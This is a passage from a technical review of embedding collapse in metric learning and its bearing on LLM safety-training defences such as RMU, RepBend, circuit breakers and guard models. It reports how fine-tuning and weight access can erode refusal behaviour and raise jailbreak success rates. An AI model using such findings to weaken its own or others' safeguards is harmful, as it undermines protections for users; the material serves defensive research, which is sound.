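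*Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (Wu, Manmatha and colleagues, 2017) recommended unsquared distance for this reason, but also noted that when two points nearly coincide, small random errors in training largely determine the direction from one to the other. The push then has its full length but an almost random direction, so it may still fail to separate them.

There is little experimental evidence that squared distance makes collapse more likely. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, noticed this effect in early trials and used unsquared distance from then on, without a side-by-side test. Wu and colleagues did compare the two, on a product image search task. With semi-hard negatives, the nearest image showed the right product for 49.7% of queries with squared distance and 47.4% with unsquared distance. With their own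 sampling method, the figures were 53.4% and 54.5%. The comparison provides little evidence about collapse because neither sampling method concentrates on the hardest negatives.

### Two conflicting reports about the hardest negatives

Schroff and colleagues favoured semi-hard negatives because the hardest ones could lead to a collapsed model early in training. They do not say how often this happened. They describe the collapsed model as $f(x) = 0$, but FaceNet scales its embeddings to length 1, so a collapsed network would put every face at the same point on a sphere rather than at zero. Hermans and colleagues left such scaling out of their final experiments, partly because it can hide a slow collapse from anyone monitoring the lengths of the embeddings.

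Training did not collapse in a study of person re-identification, the task of finding the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. For each anchor, the study used the farthest positive and the nearest negative within a small batch. The batches held 72 images (18 people with four images each) for a large pretrained network and 128 images for a smaller one. Both networks produced embeddings of 128 numbers.

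They also tried searching a large part of the dataset for hard triplets between rounds of training. The table gives the smaller network's mean average precision, which measures how high the correct images rank in a search.

| Margin | Random triplets | Hard triplets from a large part of the dataset | Hardest triplets within each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.8% | 16.6% (stuck) | 65.1% |
| 0.2 | 41.7% | 61.4% | 65.3% |
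| 0.5 | 43.5% | 32.0% (stuck) | 65.1% |
| 1.0 | 43.6% | 41.5% | 63.8% |

Hermans and colleagues describe the run with margin 0.1 as collapsed, but the top search result was still correct for 36.6% of queries. The embeddings cannot have been identical, because that would leave no basis for ranking results. They had presumably bunched together while keeping some of their relative order.

The training logs show how a network collapses to one point. All embeddings first move towards their common centre. They then have to pass one another to reach those of the same person's other images, before the groups spread out. In a very small network, the embeddings stayed crowded together for much longer. Hermans and colleagues think that training gets stuck at this stage when the margin is too large and the initial spread too small. The table fits this explanation poorly, because the runs got stuck at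 margins of 0.1 and 0.5 but not at 0.2 or 1.0.

### Number of samples against number of dimensions

*Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (Xu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) tried to reconcile the two reports by proposing that training on the hardest negatives fails when the number of samples searched is much greater than the number of embedding dimensions. Both reports used 128 dimensions, but Hermans and colleagues searched 72 samples and succeeded, while Schroff and colleagues searched thousands and saw collapse.

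The argument starts from all the networks that put every triplet in the right order. Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the triplet loss on the hardest triplets measures how far the current network is from the nearest of these. If the nearest one is itself collapsed, they expect training to end there. Let the *diameter* be the largest distance between any two embeddings. Their result then gives

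$$\text{diameter after training} \;\ge\; \text{diameter before training} \;-\; c \times \text{initial loss},$$

where $c$ is a constant. A larger batch contains harder triplets, which raises the initial loss and lowers this bound. More dimensions should increase the initial diameter by more than they increase the loss. The inequality can guarantee that a network will not collapse, but it can't show that one will. When the right-hand side is negative, any diameter is possible.

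The later version of the paper (Xu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) adds experiments on pedestrian photographs. The researchers fixed the dimension at 128, tried 20 batch compositions of 4 to 576 images, and trained three networks on each. The diameter shrank as the batches grew, and the networks collapsed at the largest sizes. The researchers also fixed the batch at 32 images and varied the dimension from 4 to 1,024. Networks with fewer dimensions were more likely to collapse.

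These experiments are better evidence than the comparison between the two older papers, which also differ in their images, networks and distance functions. However, the experiments all use a margin of zero. A collapsed network then has zero loss and counts as ordering every triplet correctly, because the positive is no farther from the anchor than the negative. With FaceNet's margin of 0.2, a collapsed network is stuck at a positive loss. The experiments therefore support the role of batch size and dimension but don't reproduce the case they were meant to explain.

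### Attraction stronger than repulsion

Wu and colleagues trace collapse to an imbalance in the triplet loss, which pulls the positive toward the anchor more strongly than it pushes the negative away. With squared distance, the strength of each force is twice the distance from the anchor. If the positive is at distance 1.2 and the negative at 0.1, the pull has strength 2.4 and the push 0.2. Choosing the farthest positives and the nearest negatives maximizes this imbalance, and all points gather in one place.

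Xuan and colleagues found two further reasons why the push is weak. The first applies when the network scales its embeddings to length 1. A loss based on inner products pushes the negative in the direction opposite to the anchor's vector. If the two vectors nearly coincide, this mostly shortens the negative, and the scaling then restores its length. Second, a change in the weights affects similar images in similar ways, so when the network moves an anchor towards a distant positive, it tends to drag a nearby negative along.

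They then changed the loss so that hard triplets only push the negative away and no longer pull the anchor and the positive together. Networks could then train on the hardest negatives, and they set new records on image collections whose classes vary a lot internally. This is the most direct evidence for the imbalance account, because the change removes the attraction but keeps the hard negatives.

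Too little attraction causes a different failure. Martzloff, Posocco and Ferré (2023), in *A Fair Classifier Embracing Triplet Collapse*, used a copy of the anchor as its own positive, which reduces the attraction to zero. The embeddings gathered in a few tight clusters in the corners of the available space, not at one point. Martzloff and colleagues also attribute collapse to an imbalance of forces, but only as a hypothesis.

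### What the frozen reference model changes

In FaceNet, the anchor, the positive and the negative all move during training, and the loss depends only on the distances between them. The retain loss in safety training instead compares each benign hidden state with a target that never moves. Suppose that training has brought all benign states to one vector $v$. The squared retain loss, as in RMU, is then the average of $\|v - h_B\|^2$, which is zero only if all the original states were already equal to $v$. The gradient on each state is

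$$2(v - h_B),$$

which vanishes only for a text whose original state happened to be $v$. If two benign states started at 0 and 10 on a line and both are now at 5, each has a loss of 25. Their gradients are 10 and −10, so the next step moves them apart again. The plain distance in circuit breakers also pulls each state back to its own target.

The two gradients in this example add up to zero, so a network that could only move all its states together would be stuck at their average. *REFINE* proves a similar result for a reconstruction loss, which also compares outputs with fixed targets, and adds that the stall exists only under this restriction. A language model is not restricted this way, because it receives different tokens for different texts and can move their states separately. Safety training also begins with every benign state on its target, so the retain loss would have to keep rising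 until the states collapsed.

Even contradictory labels would not produce a constant solution. Imagine that RMU's training data listed every text as both harmful and benign, and write $\alpha$ now for RMU's retain weight. The best position for a text's hidden state would be

$$\frac{c\,u + \alpha h}{1+\alpha},$$

a compromise between the random target $c\,u$ and the original state $h$. With $\alpha = 1$, the differences between texts would shrink to half their original size. They would disappear only at $\alpha = 0$.

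The triplet defence compares benign states with the harmful mean, which moves during training, but its benign triplet also includes a fixed target, the state's original position. After a total collapse, each benign state would coincide with the harmful mean, so its loss would be the margin of 500 plus its distance from its original position. This is no lower than the loss before training, which is at most 500. The KL terms in RepBend and the triplet defence also discourage collapse, because a collapsed model would predict the same next word after every benign text.

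None of the four methods prevents a collapse confined to harmful text. RMU is designed to produce one, since its loss on harmful text reaches zero precisely when all harmful states equal $c\,u$. In the triplet defence, the harmful loss is zero if all harmful states share one point at least 1,500 from each of their original positions. RepBend and circuit breakers also do nothing to keep harmful states apart.

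### Training without a retain loss

Without its retain loss, RMU could reach its minimum loss of zero with a network that outputs $c\,u$ for every input. A constant output would also satisfy the triplet defence without its benign triplet and KL term, provided that the output was far enough from the original harmful states. The retain loss and similar terms on benign text therefore prevent collapse. A frozen reference model would not prevent it if the model supplied targets only for harmful text.

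The retraining experiments by Simko and colleagues do not test this, because every version still pulled benign states towards their original positions. Circuit breakers come closer, because a tenth of the way through training on Llama-3-8B, the retain loss has a weight of only 0.5, against 9.5 for the rerouting loss. The finished model shows no damage, but the retain weight rises later in training, which could have repaired any earlier damage.

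A total collapse would be easy to notice. If every token had the same hidden state at one layer, the model would make the same prediction after every prompt. Its score on MMLU, whose questions have four options, would be about 25%. Simko and colleagues measured 63.7% for the original Llama-3-8B, 63.6% for circuit breakers, 60.3% for RepBend and 63.9% for the triplet defence.

The model trained with RepBend did lose other abilities. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 49.1%, and its score for written answers on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell from 46.4% to 2.1%. Simko and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to its defensive training. The damage is serious, but it is not collapse, because a collapsed model could not solve about half of the GSM8K problems.

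Unlearning can make a model useless if nothing in the training preserves its performance on ordinary text. Gradient ascent reverses normal training by making the model worse at predicting the text it should forget. When *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) tested it without any other loss, the model's usefulness quickly fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. Forgetting improved briefly, then deteriorated too. The paper calls this "catastrophic collapse" and attributes it to the loss, which has no lower limit and can keep changing the model's output by a constant amount at each step.

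Its proposed replacement, NPO, also uses a frozen reference model. Let $r$ be the probability that the model assigns to the unwanted text, divided by the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The loss for one text is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + r^{\beta}\bigr),$$

where the constant $\beta$ controls how soon the push fades. The loss approaches zero as $r$ does. With $\beta = 1$, the push starts out as strong as in gradient ascent and drops to 18% of that strength once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits the lower bound on the loss for the more stable training. According to *UPCORE* (2025), adding a retain loss to NPO gives a better balance between forgetting and general ability.

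These results are only indirect evidence about total collapse. Gradient ascent acts on the model's predictions, and a model can write gibberish while its hidden states still differ between texts. The breakdown also has two possible causes, the missing retain loss and the unlimited push. NPO limits only the push, and this slows the breakdown, so the missing retain loss cannot be the whole explanation.

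The design of the four safety methods prevents total collapse. Collapse would require every input to share one hidden state, and a retain loss on a varied sample of benign text is enough to stop training from settling there, but only if the loss has substantial weight. An unstable run could still ruin the model in another way. The retain loss also doesn't guarantee that hidden states will be preserved for benign text unlike the sample. These may move far from their original values without total collapse.

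## Collapse of one class, or of most dimensions

A network can lose information even if its embeddings are not all identical. In *class collapse*, all members of a class share one embedding, but different classes can still have different embeddings. In *dimensional collapse*, the embeddings differ, but only along a few of the available directions.

Suppose a network represents each photograph of Ana or Ben as an embedding of 128 numbers. After total collapse, every photograph has the same embedding. After class collapse, all photographs of Ana share one embedding and all photographs of Ben share another. After dimensional collapse, every photograph can have its own embedding, but all the embeddings might lie on a single line.

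Class collapse leads to dimensional collapse when there are few classes. If each of $K$ classes shrinks to a point, the embeddings vary in at most $K-1$ directions. Safety training usually distinguishes only harmful from benign text, so if both classes collapsed completely, the 4,096-dimensional hidden states of Llama-3-8B would vary in only one direction. Dimensional collapse can occur without class collapse, because points on a line can all be different.

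Researchers usually detect dimensional collapse from singular values, which measure how far the embeddings spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also lists measures of how evenly the embeddings spread across these directions, such as entropy. Singular values in the proportions 25:25:25:25 and 97:1:1:1 both give a rank of 4, but their entropies are 1.39 and 0.17.

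Pushing dissimilar inputs apart prevents total collapse, but *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) showed that dimensional collapse still happens. This is possible because embeddings can be separated within a few dimensions. For example, twelve embeddings can sit 30 degrees apart around a circle, which takes up only two dimensions however many the network has.

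### Why class collapse hurts the search for unseen classes

Class collapse does little harm if a network only has to recognise the classes it was trained on. But retrieval systems often have to search among classes that were not in the training data, and the distinctions lost in the collapse can matter for that search.

*Improved Embeddings with Easy Positive Triplet Mining* (Xuan, Stylianou and Pless, 2019) gives the example of cardinals, a bird species with colourful males and brown females. A loss that pulls all cardinals to one point teaches the network to ignore colour, which may be what distinguishes two species it has never seen. The network may also have to memorise which different-looking images belong together, which doesn't help with a new species.

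A search succeeds if the query lies close to one correct image, wherever the other correct images are. Xuan and colleagues therefore use only the *easy positive*, the image of the same class already nearest to the anchor. Training then moves an image of a male cardinal towards an image of another male, and the images of females can form their own cluster.

They tested this on photographs of cars, training on 98 car models and searching among 98 others. Each batch held 128 images, and they varied how many came from each class. With two images per class, each image has only one positive, so the nearest and the farthest are the same. As the number per class grew to 16, accuracy rose for networks trained on the nearest positive and fell for networks trained on the farthest. This is good evidence that pulling distant members of a class together causes the damage, because the two versions differ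 only in the positive. Images from unseen classes also landed close to the training clusters when the loss pulled whole classes together, and less often when it used the nearest positive.

In *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses*, Levi, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tested easy positives on images of handwritten letters from 30 alphabets. They trained networks with each image's alphabet as its label and withheld which letter it showed. They then checked whether the nearest image came from the same alphabet and whether it showed the same letter.

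| Nearest image is correct | Triplet loss, semi-hard examples | With easy positives |
|---|---|---|
| Training alphabets, by alphabet | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| Training alphabets, by letter | 70.3% | 77.5% |
| Unseen alphabets, by alphabet | 71.0% | 85.2% |
| Unseen alphabets, by letter | 49.4% | 68.4% |

The network trained with the ordinary triplet loss fits the training labels almost perfectly but does worse on everything else. The network with more class collapse would therefore have scored better in a test on the training classes alone.

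Easy positives help more when a class has distinct subgroups. They raised the accuracy of the triplet loss from 76.1% to 78.3% on car photographs, which fall into groups by viewpoint, but only from 61.5% to 61.8% on bird photographs.

### Why the triplet loss can collapse a class

Unlike the pairwise contrastive loss, the triplet loss lets a class stay spread out as long as other classes are far enough away. But Levi and colleagues prove that if some labels are wrong at random, the average triplet loss is lowest when every class collapses.

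A single triplet shows how this happens. Take two images of one class and one image of another, and suppose that each label is wrong 10% of the time. With probability 0.73, the labels pick out the correct positive and negative for the anchor. With probability 0.09, they swap the two. Let $g$ be the anchor's squared distance to the true negative minus its squared distance to the true positive. With a margin of 0.2, the average loss is

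$$0.73\,\max(0,\;0.2-g) \;+\; 0.09\,\max(0,\;0.2+g).$$

This is 0.164 at $g=0$, 0.036 at $g=0.2$ and 0.063 at $g=0.5$. The best gap is exactly the margin when there are label errors, though any gap above 0.2 would be equally good without them.

If every triplet has the same gap, all members of a class must be equally far from one another. In a space of $m$ dimensions, at most $m+1$ distinct points can be equally far apart, so a class with more than $m+1$ members can meet the condition only by shrinking to one point.

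The theorem describes the best possible embedding, which training may not reach. Levi and colleagues did see classes collapse on clean data when they labelled handwritten digits only as odd or even and trained a network with two-dimensional embeddings. They explain the collapse by treating the network's limited ability to fit the data as another kind of label noise.

### Safety losses that reward a collapsed harmful class

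Three of the four safety methods pull harmful hidden states together on purpose, but they differ in how much spread they allow.

RMU allows none, because every harmful token has the same target.

RepBend aligns only the directions of harmful states. Their lengths can still differ, but those differences preserve little information. Llama-3 and Mistral rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer computes its update, so later layers depend mostly on the direction.

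The triplet defence allows harmful states to spread out more the farther they move from their original positions. A state that has moved 1,800 can lie up to 300 from the harmful mean without adding to the loss, and one that has moved 3,000 can lie up to 1,500 from it.

Circuit breakers do not pull harmful states together at all, so different texts can turn in different directions.

### Random targets in the circuit-breaker experiments

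Zou and colleagues compared their rerouting loss with three losses that use random targets. RMU's loss uses a fixed random vector. The other two draw a new random vector at every training step and pull the direction of the harmful states towards it. The vector's entries are all positive in one version and centred on zero in the other. The table gives the average attack success rate over six attacks.

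| Target for harmful states | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed random vector (RMU) | did not converge | 2.8% |
| New positive random vector at each step | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| New zero-centred random vector at each step | did not converge | not reported |
| None, only away from the original direction (circuit breakers) | 2.5% | 7.0% |

A target that changes at every step should pull the harmful states together if the target vectors are positive. When their entries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, almost every target lies about 30 degrees from the vector whose entries are all equal, while two targets lie about 41 degrees from each other. The best direction for every harmful state is therefore that of the equal-entry vector, so the changing target rewards a shared direction much as RepBend does.

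Zero-centred vectors have no such middle. In a space of thousands of dimensions, any direction is nearly at right angles to almost every target, so no direction is better than another on average and training has nothing consistent to follow. Zou and colleagues do not explain why this version failed, but this geometry would explain it. RMU's loss also failed on Llama-3-8B, where the target never changed, so that failure needs another explanation, possibly poor tuning of the target's length.

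The results do not settle whether a shared destination makes a model safer. Of the two losses that converged on Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers had the lower attack success rate, and both scored 8.0 on the MT-Bench conversation test. On Mistral-7B, the losses with random targets had lower attack success rates, but Zou and colleagues found that they also reduced the model's abilities. RMU's loss scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.5 for circuit breakers. The experiments did not measure how tightly the harmful states clustered, and the losses also differ in whether they constrain a state's length.

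### The case for one destination

If harmful states collapse completely at some layer, the later layers cannot recover what the request was about, because they compute only from the hidden states they receive. If the tokens of a question about poison have the same states as those of a question about malware, the later layers cannot produce detailed instructions for either. Class collapse is a defect in a retrieval system because it destroys detail, but safety training aims to destroy detail in the states of harmful text.

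Moving all harmful states towards one target can also make the response predictable, whereas circuit breakers often produce gibberish. Zou and colleagues suggested using a refusal direction or the embedding of the end-of-text token as the target, but left this to later work. RepBend attempts something similar by aligning harmful answers with refusals.

The most direct evidence in favour is the retraining experiment by Simko and colleagues, in which adding the pull towards the harmful mean made attacks on input vectors less successful.

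The argument that collapse destroys information is much weaker if the collapse is only approximate. The partly collapsed network of Hermans and colleagues could still rank photographs, and later layers of a language model might likewise amplify small differences between harmful states. An attacker with access to the weights could train those layers to do so.

### The case against it

Some harmful requests need more than a refusal. A person who asks about methods of suicide should also be referred to a crisis line, while someone who asks for a computer virus doesn't need that referral. If the hidden states for all harmful requests have merged, the model can still refuse both, but those states can't be used to determine which request needs the referral.

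Collapse may also make a defence less reliable on kinds of harm missing from the training data, just as it makes retrieval less reliable on unseen classes. To test this, researchers would have to train the same defence with and without the pull, leaving one kind of harm out of the training data, and then attack both versions with requests of that kind. Simko and colleagues removed parts of the loss but not kinds of harm, so they did not test this.

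*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. Its method, COCA, rewrites the answers in the training data so that the model names the harmful concepts in a request before refusing. Given a question about evading the police, for example, the model writes "evading law enforcement, illegal activities", checks whether these are unsafe, and then declines. This is meant to concentrate information about harmfulness in a linear subspace of the hidden states, where simple edits can change it.

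COCA is thus meant to produce mild dimensional collapse while keeping the kinds of harm distinct. Yang and colleagues combined it with LoFiT, a technique that adds learned vectors to a model's internal activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of six jailbreaks fell from 44.9% with ordinary refusals to 10.4% with the rewritten answers. The model's average score in mathematics and coding rose slightly, from 43.6% to 44.3%.

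They then replaced the specific concepts with one generic label, such as "violation of ethical guidelines", for all unsafe requests. This change and another simplification of the reasoning each made all six jailbreaks more successful, by 3.5 to 36 percentage points. Distinguishing kinds of harm therefore seems to help. But a model that always writes the same label also gets less practice analysing requests, which could explain the difference even if the arrangement of the hidden states doesn't change. COCA also trains on text rather than with a contrastive loss.

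Dependence on a few directions is a separate risk, because a small change to the weights that disturbs those directions can weaken the response to every kind of harm at once. *RefusalGuard* traces this process in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose refusals depend on a low-dimensional region of its hidden states. After fine-tuning on only 10 harmful examples, the hidden states of harmful requests aligned less with that region, the region had rotated, and attacks succeeded more often. Penalizing changes within the region kept attack success rates close to those of the original model. This supports a causal role for these directions, but it does not show that contrastive safety training makes a model depend on fewer of them.

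The mechanism of class collapse is therefore present in RMU and RepBend, and to a lesser degree in the triplet defence, but no evidence links it to any damage. In the one experiment that isolates the pull, the pull made attacks less successful.

### Noise instead of a shared point

RepNoise, a 2024 defence against harmful fine-tuning, instead trains harmful states to resemble random samples from a Gaussian distribution, which spreads in every direction. In 4,096 dimensions, two such samples with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension are typically about 90 apart and almost at right angles. If the harmful states matched this distribution, they would show neither class collapse nor dimensional collapse.

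Spreading states out does not by itself preserve the differences between kinds of harm. If a state's position is pure noise, the states for two questions about poison are no closer together than those for a question about poison and one about malware. By making the differences between states meaningless, RepNoise can therefore destroy the same information that RMU can destroy by making the states identical. Using noise does avoid relying on a single direction, though.

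### Losses that preserve differences within a class

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, train the hidden states of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Their method, CRAFT, sorts this reasoning into safe, unsafe and "rethink", a transitional kind whose hidden states lie between the other two. The contrastive loss is

$$L = L_{\text{proto}} + \omega_{\text{inst}}\,L_{\text{inst}} + \omega_{\text{cal}}\,L_{\text{cal}} .$$

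The first term separates the three groups, the second, called the instance term, applies to individual pieces of reasoning, and the third calibrates a safety score. Instance terms usually pull two versions of the same example together and push other examples away, including members of the same class. If CRAFT's term does the same, it works against class collapse.

The next stage of CRAFT may undo some of this. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired behaviour, and part of the reward is higher when hidden states are close to the mean of the safe group and far from the mean of the unsafe group. This again draws the states towards one place, this time the safe region.

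The abstract of *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* gives an average improvement of 79.0% in the safety of the reasoning and 87.7% in the safety of the final answers. The conference slides give 82.1% and 89.6%. The slides do not include a version without the instance term, so these gains do not measure the effect of preserving differences within a class.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested the effect of adding such differences in a detector that reads requests before a language model answers them. They first trained a sentence encoder to place harmful texts near each other, benign texts near each other, and the two classes far apart. They then divided each class into 4 to 12 clusters. The detector classifies a new text by comparing its distance to the nearest harmful cluster centre with its distance to the nearest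 benign one.

An additional training stage used the harmful clusters as new labels. It pulled together texts from the same harmful cluster, pushed different harmful clusters apart, and kept separating harmful from benign texts. This stage was repeated five times. The silhouette score in the table measures how clearly groups separate, and its best value is 1.

| | WildGuardMix, before | WildGuardMix, after | BeaverTailsQA, before | BeaverTailsQA, after |
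|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, among harmful clusters | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Silhouette, harmful against benign | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy of the detector | 94.1% | 91.2% | 80.5% | 79.3% |

The harmful clusters became much more distinct, but the boundary between harmful and benign texts became less clear and the detector made more mistakes. Qiu and Li attribute this to a mismatch between two aims, separating kinds of harm and separating harmful texts from benign ones. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the same embeddings fell less, from 94.4% to 92.8% on WildGuardMix.

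Results were mixed on TomGibbs, a set of conversations in which attackers spread a request over several turns. On complete prompts, the detector's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.7%, while the classifier's rose from 92.4% to 95.3%. When the detector processed each conversation turn by turn, its accuracy rose from 63.4% to 89.3%, but before the extra stage it had flagged every conversation, including the benign ones. Its decision threshold also changed from 0.25 to 0.60 between the two tests, so the gain may not come from the new clusters.

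These experiments are compatible with the results on easy positives. Easy positives only weaken the pull within a class, whereas Qiu and Li added a push between its parts. They also compared the detectors before and after the extra stage only on the datasets they had trained on. On the handwritten alphabets, easy positives likewise lowered accuracy on the training labels, from 99.9% to 94.5%, but helped on alphabets the network had not seen. Finding out whether separate harmful clusters help with new kinds of harm would require a similar test.

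### Guard models that lost their safety after benign fine-tuning

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens requests before they reach the main model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. They used ordinary fine-tuning, with no contrastive or retain loss.

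They gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its responses for keywords that indicate a refusal. They also measured the distance between the average hidden states of harmful and benign prompts in the last layer they examined.

| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Class distance before | Class distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 12.19 | 0.00 |
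| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 11.03 | 7.94 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% | 15% | 12.34 | 9.97 |

Granite Guardian went from 17 refusals to none, and the researchers classed all 20 of its responses to the harmful prompts as ambiguous rather than compliant. Hossain and colleagues propose a "specialization hypothesis" to explain the severity. They argue that guard models store safety information in a few directions, which is efficient but makes the information easy to destroy. As evidence, they report that 77% of the change in Granite Guardian's hidden states lay within 32 directions chosen to capture the difference between harmful and benign prompts.

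That figure measures where the states moved, not how concentrated the safety information was beforehand. The 32 directions also capture much of the ordinary variation between prompts, so if all states moved to one point, most of the change would lie in those directions whether or not safety depended on them.

Granite Guardian's result looks more like total collapse than the collapse of one class. The distance between the class averages and the similarity between the new and original hidden states both fell to zero. A numerical fault that set every state to the same value would produce the same pattern. The other two guards kept most of the distance between the classes.

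The refusal test is also weak. It has only 20 prompts, so each response counts for five percentage points. Guard models normally output a verdict such as "unsafe", which a search for refusal phrases can miss. Before fine-tuning, LlamaGuard-3 "refused" one prompt and gave 18 ambiguous responses, so its apparent improvement to three refusals is hard to interpret. A larger test of WildGuard on four benchmarks, with LlamaGuard-3 as the judge, gives firmer evidence of damage. The attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

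Hossain and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving hidden states away from their original positions along the 32 directions. This works like a retain loss limited to those directions, except that it covers harmful prompts as well as benign ones. Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts after this training. The distance between the harmful and benign classes was 11.36, close to its original value, even though 63% of the earlier shift along these directions remained.

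## Distances that grow without limit

Collapse brings embeddings too close together. The opposite failure occurs when a loss rewards distance without limit, because a network can then keep lowering its loss just by making its vectors longer. Take a loss with no margin that adds the squared distance of a similar pair and subtracts that of a dissimilar pair:

$$L = D_{\text{similar}}^2 - D_{\text{dissimilar}}^2 .$$

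With distances of 1 and 2, the loss is −3. Making every embedding twice as long doubles both distances and lowers the loss to −12, and making them ten times their original length lowers it to −300. This scaling doesn't change the order of the search results, so it doesn't improve retrieval. The loss has no minimum, so training has no natural stopping point.

### Margin, fixed length and cosine distance

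The margin in the pairwise contrastive loss of Hadsell and colleagues solves this problem because moving dissimilar pairs further apart no longer lowers the loss once their distance reaches $m$. Longer vectors also increase the loss on similar pairs by moving them apart.

The triplet loss also has a margin, but applies it only to the difference between two distances. Suppose the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by 0.1 in squared distance, and the margin is 0.2. Making all embeddings 1.41 times as long doubles the gap and brings the loss to zero, without changing the order of any search results. If embedding length is unconstrained, the margin therefore stops the growth but guarantees little about how well the classes are separated. This may be why the choice of margin hardly mattered when Hermans and colleagues trained on the hardest triplets in each batch without constraining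 length.

FaceNet keeps distances bounded by scaling every embedding to length 1. Cosine distance is also bounded, because it equals half the squared distance between the scaled vectors. Scaling changes the network's output, whereas cosine distance leaves the output vector's length free to change. That length doesn't matter in a face recognition system that compares only angles, but it can matter in a language model, where later layers add their outputs to the unscaled vector.

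| Term that separates a dissimilar pair | Lowest value | Strength of the push | Can longer vectors alone lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-D$ | none | constant | yes, forever |
| $-D^2$ | none | grows with distance | yes, forever |
| $\max(0, m-D)$ | 0 | constant up to $m$, then zero | yes, up to $m$ |
| $-D$, vectors scaled to length 1 | −2 | fades to zero at opposite points | no |
| $\max(0, \cos)$ | 0 | zero beyond 90° | no |

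### A margin that no distance can reach

Fixing the length creates a new risk, because the margin can then be larger than any possible gap. On a sphere of radius 1, squared distances cannot exceed 4, and only two classes can be that far apart. For $K$ classes that are all equally far from one another, the largest possible squared distance is

$$\frac{2K}{K-1},$$

which is 3 for three classes and barely above 2 for a thousand. A face recognition system with thousands of people therefore cannot satisfy a margin of 2.5 for every pair of people, even if all photographs of each person share one embedding. FaceNet's margin of 0.2 is far below this limit.

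When distances cannot grow large enough to satisfy the margin, no triplet ever becomes easy. Martzloff and colleagues studied this case with a small network that turned each record from an income survey into three numbers. Its final softmax kept the squared distance between any two embeddings at or below 2. They trained the network to separate people with high and low incomes, then checked how well a separate classifier could recover each person's income group and sex from the embedding. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

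| Margin | Recovery of income group | Recovery of sex |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 0.888 |
| 1 | 0.918 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.679 |
| 100 | 0.861 | 0.679 |

Margins of 3 and 100 give identical results because the embeddings can't reach either one, so the margin only adds a constant to the loss and doesn't affect the gradient. Training keeps pushing the embeddings until they collect in the corners of the available space, which destroys information not captured by the labels. Martzloff and colleagues wanted this effect because they were trying to hide people's sex from later classifiers, but it would harm a search for unseen classes. They call their experiments preliminary, and their results varied with the network's random initialization.

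### RepBend's unlimited push

Simko and colleagues show that RepBend's loss, apart from its KL term, can be written as a triplet loss with an arbitrarily large margin. RepBend's hidden states also have no fixed length, so they can move arbitrarily far. The term $-\alpha\|h'_H - h_H\|$ pushes every harmful state away from its original position with the same strength however far it has already moved.

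This distance does not necessarily disrupt the model. A state that triples in length without changing direction has moved by twice its original length. Llama-3 and Mistral rescale each state before passing it to a layer, so the next layer would receive the same input. RepBend's low attack success rates suggest that the harmful states do change direction, although increasing the distance does not require this.

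Simko and colleagues write that RepBend's distance terms can diverge to negative infinity, so training needs careful stopping criteria and the loss weights are hard to balance. They argue this from the formula. They tested the published RepBend model but did not report a training run that diverged.

Yousefpour and colleagues' choice of settings supports the argument. They tried 150, 300, 450 and 600 training steps, and settled on 300 for Mistral-7B and 450 for Llama-3-8B. For two more models, Gemma2-2B and Qwen2.5-14B, they kept the loss weights and tuned only the learning rate and the number of steps. These two settings determine how far an unlimited push can move the states before training ends.

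The RepBend paper also acknowledges that the method is sometimes sensitive to its settings, especially the loss weights. In its experiments, the weight $\beta$, which aligns harmful states with each other, hardly mattered as long as it was above zero. Setting $\alpha$, the weight of the push, between 0.25 and 0.5 gave a good balance between safety and usability. Without the KL term, the model refused more benign requests, while a large KL weight made attacks more successful.

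The formula may explain the upper end of that range. The retain loss has a weight of ½, and Yousefpour and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. If training moves every hidden state, harmful or benign, by the same vector of length $r$, the retain loss rises by $r/2$ and the push term falls by $r/2$. These changes cancel if both terms combine layers and tokens in the same way. The alignment term favours the shift, because adding the same long vector to every state makes their directions more similar. Only the KL term opposes it. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, which was also in their search, the push term would outweigh the retain loss, and training could lower the total loss without teaching the model to tell harmful text from benign.

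### Two measurements of RepBend's abilities

Yousefpour and colleagues report that RepBend lowered Llama-3-8B's average over eight tests of general ability only slightly, from 67.1 to 65.9. This conflicts with the severe damage that Simko and colleagues found on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The table compares the tests that both groups ran, with the original model's score before the arrow and RepBend's after it.

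| Test | Yousefpour and colleagues | Simko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.5 → 73.0 | 75.4 → 49.1 |
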